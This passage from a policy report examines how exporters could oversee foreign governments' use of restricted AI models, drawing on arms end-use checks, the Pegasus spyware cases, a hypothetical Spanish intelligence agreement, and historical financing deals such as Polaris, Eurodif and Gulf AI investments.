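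Under Blue Lantern, officials may check a buyer before they approve a licence, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year they began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed over 350, of which 27% ended unfavourably, according to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In nine cases officials could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Officials use a watch list of about 295,000 names to help decide whom to check, so the 27% should not be read as the share of all arms buyers who cheat. After an unfavourable check, officials can refuse the licence, remove a company from it or refer the case for enforcement.

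Golden Sentry relies on military staff at American embassies, who must look at one American-supplied item each quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For more sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices, they check serial numbers and storage every year. One official told auditors that he always inspected the seals on missile containers and examined the missile if a seal was broken.

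*U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), faulted the follow-up on possible violations. It found 158 of them in the Defense Department's records, while the State Department had reported three to Congress since 2019. In one case, an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile. The records included the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed, but the State Department official responsible said he had never investigated it. GAO also examined 12 incidents in 12 countries and found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the investigations were open.

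Golden Sentry is also better at finding missing weapons than misused ones. GAO concluded in 2022 that the checks were not designed to show whether a foreign army was using its weapons for authorised purposes. An inspector can account for every rifle in an armoury without learning how soldiers have used them. News reports and social media were the source for 12 of the incidents in the records.

In another case, somebody reported that a foreign partner might be using an American aircraft for unauthorised purposes. State Department officials decided this was not a violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on its use. An AI agreement that only says "defensive use" would risk the same result.

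More staff can improve supervision. The Intercept (2025) reported that early reviews found serious gaps in the tracking of weapons sent to Ukraine, and that compliance improved markedly after the United States expanded its checks and hired more people to do them. But those checks depended on serial numbers, which copied files don't have.

### Pegasus

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the closest precedent for selling a restricted AI model to a government. It can read messages on a phone and switch on the phone's microphone, in some cases without the owner clicking anything. NSO sells only to governments, and Israel's defence ministry must license the exports. NSO says it vets its customers and allows them to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime.

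Customers used Pegasus against other people anyway. In 2019 they targeted about 1,400 WhatsApp accounts in 20 countries, including those of journalists and human rights advocates, according to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*. In July 2021 a group of news organisations working with Amnesty International reported many more cases. Most of the evidence came from outsiders, including researchers at Amnesty and at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, who found traces of Pegasus on victims' phones.

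NSO said it could not see whom its customers were watching, though it could demand their logs if it suspected misuse and could cut them off. It occasionally acted on suspected misuse. In August 2020 an NSO manager told Cherie Blair, a lawyer who advised the company, that someone might have used Pegasus against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her lawyer, Fiona Shackleton. An English judge later found that the ruler's agents had done so, and NSO ended the customer's contract. A supplier can sometimes detect misuse by a government customer, but in this case NSO did so only after the customer had spied on its target.

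In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, which restricts American companies from supplying it. The company had acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021). Later that month, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools from 102 to 37. The countries removed included Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

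Spain stayed on the shortened list of approved countries. In April 2022 Citizen Lab reported that someone had used Pegasus to target more than 60 people connected with the Catalan independence movement, mostly before 2021. The head of Spain's intelligence service reportedly told a parliamentary committee that the service had spied on 18 of them with a judge's approval. The Spanish government also revealed that someone had put Pegasus on the prime minister's phone. Shortening the list removes some obvious risks, but being on it doesn't indicate how an approved government will behave.

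American investors led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, have since bought NSO, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, has become its executive chairman, according to Jacobs, in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market*. Friedman says NSO is now far more careful about whom it licenses. US officials told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the Trump administration would not seek to remove NSO from the Entity List, and the company was still on it in June 2026. Tech Policy Press has suggested that moving to an American corporate structure could make the listing redundant, because the list applies only to foreign companies.

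American courts have also restrained NSO. A jury awarded WhatsApp's owner, Meta, $167 million in May 2025. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge later cut the award to $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. In June 2026 WhatsApp told the court that NSO had broken the order. It said fewer than ten people had received malicious links, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon.

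The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, refused in October to hold NSO in contempt. WhatsApp's investigator had found 23 new accounts that he said resembled earlier NSO tests, but WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had recognised them, because spyware makers could use the explanation to avoid detection. Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence and had not proved its case (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing similar information.

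An AI company that caught a government misusing its model would have to choose between keeping its detection methods secret and proving the breach. A contract can avoid this by letting the company suspend service on reasonable suspicion, without first persuading a judge. The customer would want something in return, such as a quick review by someone both sides trust.

### A promise to scan only Spanish networks

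In a hypothetical agreement, an American developer would supply a model like Mythos 5 to Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (CCN). The CCN protects government networks and belongs to the intelligence service that spied on the Catalans. It would use the model only to find flaws in networks run by Spanish public bodies, and would list those networks in advance. As in the Kenya example, it would have 30 days to report each flaw to the software's maker.

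| | Hosted access from the United States | Model hosted in Spain | Delivered weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | All requests and answers, until the supplier deletes them | The same if the supplier runs the site; otherwise, whatever the CCN keeps | Whatever the CCN keeps |
| Who may read them | The supplier's reviewers, and US authorities with a legal order | Staff whom Spain has cleared | The CCN, and anyone it invites |
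| Secrecy the CCN will want | No human reads a request without its consent | No log or alert leaves Spain | No foreigner enters the secure rooms |
| Can the supplier end access? | Yes, within hours | Yes if it runs the machines; otherwise, only if technical locks hold | No |

With hosted access, the supplier can compare what the CCN does with the list of networks. If the model connects to a system in Morocco, the log will show a breach the same day. The log is less useful when the CCN asks the model to read a program's code. Spanish ministries use much of the same software as French and Moroccan ones, so a request to find flaws in an email server doesn't reveal whose server the CCN has in mind. The supplier would know only that the CCN had learned of a flaw, and when.

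Hosting the model in Spain changes who can act on the logs. Spain would probably insist that the people who read them have Spanish security clearances. If one of them saw the intelligence service misusing the model and told the company's head office in California, he might be committing a crime under Spanish secrecy law. The company could ask Spain to let reviewers warn head office whenever they found a breach, without giving details. Spain might accept this, and the warning would be enough for the company to suspend service.

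If the CCN runs the machines itself on a closed network, the supplier has to rely on visits and on the customer's own reports. The Pentagon has accepted a similar arrangement since 2022, letting foreign partners in war zones count sensitive American weapons themselves and report the results. That is reasonable for an army under fire, which has an incentive to report accurately because it wants more missiles. An agency that already had the model it wanted would have less incentive, so its reports would be less reassuring.

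The accounting that nuclear inspectors depend on cannot detect the copying of delivered weights. Stealing 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves 8 kilograms less in the store, but if someone at the CCN copied the weights, an inspector would find the original in place with its seal intact, and the inventory would match the records. Officials could still check the building's security and the staff's clearances, which might prevent some thefts, but they could not confirm that none had happened.

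### Why an intelligence service would refuse the logs

A foreign spy who stole the supplier's logs would have a list of weaknesses in the Spanish state, some still unrepaired. The CCN could accept that risk for town halls but refuse it for the defence ministry.

Spain also has reason to worry about the supplier's own government. Under a 2018 law, the CLOUD Act, American courts and investigators can require American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. There is also the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 governments, and the Washington Post named Spain as one of its customers. In 2020 the Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages.

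Intelligence services also hold secrets that belong to other services. If France gives Spain a report on Russian hackers, Spain normally needs French permission to pass it on. A Spanish analyst who pasted the report into a model hosted by an American company would be giving it to that company, and perhaps to its reviewers.

A refusal gives the supplier little evidence that the service intends to break the agreement, because an honest service would give the same reasons for refusing as a dishonest one.

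### Auditors, totals, locations and expiry dates

An independent auditor could read the logs in Madrid and tell the supplier only whether the CCN had kept to the terms. This would answer most of the CCN's objections, since no secrets would leave the building. It would also help with WhatsApp's problem, because a supplier could explain its detection methods to the auditor in confidence. Choosing the auditor would be harder, because one whom Spain could dismiss would have a reason to find nothing wrong, and Spain would suspect an American of working for the CIA. The two governments could jointly appoint a few people from a third country for a fixed term and share the cost. Katten's lawyers already advise foreign data centres to write audit, suspension and termination rights into contracts with their own customers, so the clauses would be familiar.

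Aggregate reports reveal less, and officials could design them to work a little like nuclear accounting. Suppose a counter on the model records that the CCN found 300 serious flaws in three months. Software makers confirm that they received reports of 240, and another 40 are less than 30 days old:

300 − 240 − 40 = 20 flaws unaccounted for

Some of the 20 will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates. If the number kept growing, though, the supplier could ask why without seeing a single request, so aggregate reports can catch large-scale hoarding. One important difference from plutonium is that inspectors can tolerate a discrepancy of a few grams, which is too little for a bomb, whereas one good flaw may be enough to break into a foreign ministry. The totals also would not reveal that someone had used a flaw against another country in the weeks before the software's maker fixed it.

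Chip-location checks address a different problem. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip returns a signed reply, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Madrid within 4 milliseconds, it is at most about 400 kilometres away, so it is in or near Spain. This check would help officials who fear a customer will resell its hardware. But it doesn't show what the chip is doing, and the CCN's analysts could misuse a model without moving any equipment. Once a government holds the weights, it can run them on chips that nobody is checking. An agency with a closed network would also have to let in an outside signal, which it may refuse to do on principle.

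Time-limited access is the most useful of the four because the buyer has to show compliance to keep access, and the supplier can stop without proving a breach. If the CCN's access ends every 90 days unless renewed, the supplier can ask for the auditor's certificate and the quarter's totals before renewing it. For a model in a Spanish data centre, the supplier could issue a key that expires, though this works only as long as the hardware locks hold. If the supplier delivers the weights with only an expiry date in the contract, it has to rely on the CCN's promise to delete them.

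Renewal can become a formality, as the $46 billion in arms sales approved during open investigations suggests. Renewal every three months also gives Washington a new way to pressure an ally over unrelated issues. The agreement should therefore list the grounds for refusing renewal and, like Kenya's, promise notice except in an emergency.

Together these measures could make hosted access reasonably safe for the CCN's ordinary work on ministries, hospitals and town halls, where the CCN might accept full logs. For classified networks, Spain could either accept an auditor in Madrid and a model that the supplier still operates there, or use a weaker open-weight model that nobody supervises. The supplier should not put the restricted model on a closed network that Spain runs alone unless it is willing to let the whole intelligence service have the model. After such a transfer, the supplier would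 rely mostly on Spanish judges and members of parliament to supervise its use, but the Catalan case came to light because researchers in Toronto examined the phones.

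## Who pays for the transfer and what the payer gains

Someone has to pay for both the AI model and the auditors abroad who supervise it. A foreign government can pay for access from its own budget, borrow the money, invest in the company that makes the model, or share the cost of building one. These arrangements give the payer different rights, and governments have sometimes paid for one right while expecting another.

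| Arrangement | Who puts up the money | What the payer gets | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchase | The buyer | Service for the length of the contract | The supplier or its government ends the service |
| Sale run by the exporting government | The buyer, often in advance | The exporting government's own prices, contracts and inspections | The buyer depends on that government's plans |
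| Export credit | A public lender in the exporting country | Interest for the lender, and time to pay for the buyer | The debt outlasts the equipment |
| Foreign state investment in the developer | A state fund | Shares, and perhaps votes | Shares carry no right to use the product |
| Joint funding with shared rights | All the partners | An agreed part of the output and the decisions | The strongest partner asks for more |

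An ordinary contract binds only the company that signs it. In June 2026 Anthropic's paying customers lost Fable 5 along with everyone else.

### Polaris at 5% extra

The UK Foreign Office's *Polaris Sales Agreement* (1963) sets out the terms on which Britain bought the missiles Kennedy had promised Macmillan. The US Navy ordered them alongside its own, from the same contractors and with the same inspections. Britain paid the normal cost, plus 5% of the common contract prices towards American spending on research and development after 1 January 1963. The levy came to $5 million on $100 million of missiles. This was cheap because Britain paid nothing towards the earlier research, and the first Polaris submarine had already gone on patrol in 1960.

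The levy did not make Britain a part-owner of the missile, and Britain needed American consent before it let anyone else use the missiles or see the documents. It got wider rights only in work done to meet its own special requirements, for which it paid the full cost. It received a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the inventions from that work for government purposes, and the United States would help it have the resulting items made by manufacturers of its choice.

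Britain and the United States also agreed to make their future improvements to the system available to each other. AI customers have no such promise. A similar clause would have given ENISA a claim to Mythos 5.1. Britain could audit the American accounts every year, although it had to pay in dollars, a quarter in advance.

### A loan for a reactor that never ran

Export credit lets a buyer take delivery before it has the money. In the 1970s the US Export-Import Bank, a government lender, helped finance a Westinghouse reactor at Bataan in the Philippines. The reactor cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity. A new Philippine government mothballed it in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. The country finished paying off the debt in 2007, long after Westinghouse had received its money.

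The American AI exports programme offers approved sellers referrals for federal loans. Long loans are poorly suited to AI equipment. A ministry that borrows $1 billion for chips and repays the principal evenly over ten years still owes $500 million after five, when it may need new chips. A shorter loan would better match the life of the equipment but would exclude many of the poorer countries that need credit most.

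### Half the money, and less than half the uranium

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium outside their own territories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, reported in a letter in the US State Department archives that by December 1945 the Trust's members controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. That figure excluded low-grade deposits that others could develop later, and the Soviet Union soon found enough ore for its own bomb.

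The richest uranium mine was in the Belgian Congo. Paul-Henri Spaak, Belgium's foreign minister, set out the terms in a letter to the American ambassador in London (1944). Belgium would ensure delivery of ore containing about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, and the American and British governments would have first refusal on Congo ore until ten years after the delivery contract ended. If they used the ore to produce energy commercially, Belgium could take part "on equitable terms". Belgium needed their agreement before using its own ore for energy.

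Britain's formal position was stronger because it and Canada together paid half of the Trust's costs, while the United States paid the other half. But all the wartime uranium went to the American bomb programme. The US State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records that after Japan's surrender the British proposed dividing new deliveries in the same proportion as the costs. By the time the two governments renegotiated in the winter of 1947–48, Britain had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons.

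The American programme needed that ore. According to *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, testimony prepared for Congress in January 1948, British negotiators arrived with instructions not to ship a single pound of it. The Americans told them that nobody in the West would be secure if American bomb production suffered. The British went home, consulted their ministers and gave way. The United States got all the Congo's production for two years and the right to draw on most of the British stockpile. Robert Lovett thought the exchange of information that Britain got in the same deal was also "heavily loaded in our favor".

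Paying half gave Britain ore to bargain with, but it could not keep that ore from an ally it relied on for protection. Governments that jointly pay for a data centre should likewise expect the strongest partner to ask for the others' computing time in a crisis, even if the data centre is on their territory. URENCO's rule that its partner governments must agree unanimously would give the weaker partners a formal veto, but Britain was also free to refuse and still gave up the ore.

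### Iran's billion dollars

Eurodif, the French-led enrichment company, began in 1973 with Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain as partners. The plant was in France, under French law, and only the French had access to the technology. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that the Shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, and that Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium.

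Iran never received any fuel. After the 1979 revolution the new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the contract and demanded its loan back. French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled orders. In July 1991 the two foreign ministers were about to sign a settlement when Iran asked for enriched uranium after all, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France replied that the old contract had expired in 1990. The settlement at the end of the year brought Iran's repayments to $1.6 billion including interest. American prices had risen by about 175% since 1974, so in real terms Iran got back less than it had lent.

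Iran also kept its indirect 10% stake in Eurodif. It owned 40% of a holding company that owned 25% of Eurodif. But under the 1991 agreements this stake carried "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium", as the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and that Iran must enrich its own uranium. They tend to leave out that Iran cancelled first. Still, the dispute is relevant to a government investing in a foreign AI company, because Iran's financial claims more or less survived it but its claim to the enriched uranium did not.

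### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres at home, adapt ChatGPT to their languages and set up national funds for start-ups. It aimed for ten projects in the first phase, in coordination with the US government. Partner countries would also invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and "thus in continued US-led AI leadership".

A government in the programme might therefore pay twice, once for computing capacity at home and once for capacity elsewhere. The first payment resembles an ordinary purchase, but OpenAI's announcement specified no votes, share of profits or priority in a shortage in return for the second. Goldman, in *OpenAI’s Stargate plans to sell ‘democratic AI’ to the world*, called the plan short on details, and a finance ministry would ask first for the details she found missing. OpenAI's executives reportedly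 proposed an auction between rival powers when they discussed the countries plan in 2017, but OpenAI did not propose one for this programme.

### The Abu Dhabi campus

The largest Gulf project is a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it with American partners. The first 500 megawatts were due in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres. The Emirates would provide land, power and much of the money but would not run the most sensitive machines.

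In return, the Emirates promised to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE, according to White House wording quoted in MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus*. The three verbs cover different deals. An Emirati fund that builds a data centre in Texas owns it and can choose its tenants, while one that lends money to an American builder earns interest. The wording also doesn't specify whether a fund that pays a tenth of the cost may count the whole building towards the promise, or whether a centre that Americans would have built anyway counts.

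The investment and the export licences have moved together. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved the first large chip sales after the Emirates made matching investment plans. The chips arrived in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *Pax Silica and UAE US Partnerships*. Two months later Washington put the country in a more favourable category for exports. BIS cited the Emirates' status as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests. The Emirates has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and at least some officials in Washington probably had that in mind. Because the two negotiations were not kept separate, it is hard to show that security alone decided the matter.

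### What a Gulf shareholder owns

In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He was unhappy that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but he wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. He thought the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that Anthropic needed money on that scale to stay at the frontier.

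Amodei drew a sound distinction between this and building large data centres in the Gulf, which he opposed because it would put part of the AI supply chain in the hands of authoritarian governments. He wanted investors with a purely financial stake. He also admitted to a reasonable worry, that an investor who might put money into the next round would have some soft power over the company.

Anthropic has accepted some Gulf shareholders and reportedly turned others away. Singh recalls in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that Sam Bankman-Fried's shares in Anthropic were sold after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. A company linked to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought the largest block in 2024. Anthropic had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds.

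The Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's state fund, joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025 and has also invested in Elon Musk's xAI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. It had already invested in OpenAI and xAI and is a partner in the American Stargate venture, which aims to spend up to $500 billion by 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

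Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, has a share structure that gives all these funds little formal power. Its seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. Holders of the ordinary Class A shares share the remaining 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Another class, held largely by strategic partners, normally has no votes.

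The best-documented state investor is GIC, a Singaporean fund that put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic. Its stake was worth about $15 billion at the listing price, when the whole company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Chong, in *‘IPO and beyond’*. If all the shares were Class A, GIC would have

(15 ÷ 1,500) × 49.9% ≈ 0.5%

of the general votes. Nobody could direct a company with that.

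Press accounts of the listing do not give comparable figures for MGX or the Qatari fund, or report whether either has a side agreement on information, computing or access to models. American law gives foreign funds a reason to keep their rights limited. A federal committee, CFIUS, can review even a small foreign stake in some technology companies if the stake comes with a board seat or access to non-public technical information.

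Owning shares did not protect the investors' governments from the June cutoff. Singapore's GIC had co-led the February round and Abu Dhabi's MGX had taken part, but Howard Lutnick's letter cut off Singaporeans and Emiratis on the same terms as everyone else. GIC's stake did not exempt Singapore from the November chip rule either.

The soft power that Amodei worried about depends on how much a company needs further investment. According to the commentator Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed and already had about $131 billion on hand, so it can risk displeasing a Gulf fund for now. But Zvi also estimates that it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing, so it may need large investors again.

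### Washington's share of chip sales

The US government has also tried to profit from transfers directly. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China. Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had bargained him down. The arrangement raised little money, if any, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue.

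Critics made two legal objections. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application.

The government could reply that chips shipped to China straight from a Taiwanese factory were never exported from any American state. That has some force against the constitutional objection, but not against the ban on fees, which applies wherever the chips start. The government could also reply that the companies agreed to pay, but that doesn't help much when they need a licence from the government that is asking. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the service the exporter used, and a charge set as a percentage of chip revenue has the same flaw.

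In January 2026 the administration turned to a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips. H200s made in Taiwan would owe the tariff because they would enter the United States for testing before going on to China. The Constitution allows import duties, so this version is easier to defend, but its only apparent purpose is still to collect money on exports. Nvidia had the clearest grounds to sue, but it also wanted the export licences.

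### Judging a sale that earns money

A government that weighs a sale's benefits against its expected harm will be tempted to count its own share of the price as a benefit. The test then becomes

B + tV > pL

where B is the other benefits, t the government's share, V the value of the sale, p the chance of harm and L the loss. With a 25% share of a $10 billion order, tV is $2.5 billion. The government could then come out ahead on a sale whose expected harm exceeded its other benefits by nearly that much. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the whole of 2025.

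The $2.5 billion would go to the Treasury rather than the licensing officers, and most of the officers would probably try to apply the proper test. But the president appoints their superiors, and Trump announced the H200 share himself, so the officers would know what answer he wanted.

The flat 25% charge is hard to defend as a way to make sellers pay for the risk they create, because the rate is the same for harmless and dangerous sales. A charge based on risk would equal the expected harm, pL, so it would be close to nothing for a harmless sale and prohibitive for a dangerous one. The revenue also goes to the Treasury, which would not help a Taiwanese or Japanese hospital if the buyer used the chips to attack it.

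The order of events in 2025 gives some support to each side. The administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April, said in July that it would allow them, and agreed on the 15% share in August. The policy therefore changed before the deal on money, but officials reportedly issued the first licences only after Huang had met Trump and accepted the share. An ally asked to refuse similar sales to China could reasonably be suspicious, whether the money influenced the decision or officials only charged for one they had already made.

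### Paying for oversight

Smaller charges in the arms trade also show the risk of tying a supervisor's income to the sales it supervises. The Pentagon adds an administrative charge, set at 3.2% in 2018, to government-to-government arms sales, which helps to pay for Golden Sentry's checks on delivered weapons. It seems fair that customers cover part of the cost of supervising them, but the programme's income falls if the government sells fewer weapons. The State Department's registration fee for arms exporters has a similar defect. Beyond a certain number of favourable licence decisions, an exporter pays about $1,100 for each additional one and nothing extra for a refusal. The amount is too small to sway anyone, but it still rewards the department for approving exports.

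A flat fee, charged on application whatever the decision, would remove that bias. If supervising AI transfers cost $60 million a year and companies made 300 applications, the fee would be $200,000. Anthropic could easily pay that, but a small supplier might give up or pass the whole fee on to Kenya's computer emergency team. The office would still want applications to keep coming. Congress would first have to amend the Export Control Reform Act, which bars any fee.

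If a licensing office is funded by appropriations, the money Congress votes each year, its income doesn't depend on sales at all. Similarly, IAEA members pay contributions based largely on national income, so the agency earns nothing by giving a country a clean report. But whoever votes the money can withhold it. Large IAEA members sometimes pay late, and a Congress friendly to the AI companies could leave the licensing office with too few engineers to question them. The office would also struggle if applications suddenly doubled, because its budget would be set only once a year.

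The most promising source of funding is a levy on all large AI developers, whether or not they sell abroad, paid into a fund that the licensing office does not control. Congress would set the office's budget for several years, so approving another sale would not increase it. A levy on companies' total profits would also be safer under the Constitution than one on exports, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that an ordinary income tax may include profits from exporting. However, unprofitable developers would not pay it, even if their models were dangerous.

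Money held outside the ordinary budget can also escape scrutiny. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves' personal bank account to keep Congress from learning about the wartime search for uranium. A public fund with published accounts would avoid that problem, but the money could still go unspent on its intended purpose. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour towards a permanent store for their waste. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014, after a court ruling. The fund now holds more than $40 billion, but the United States still has no permanent store for that waste.
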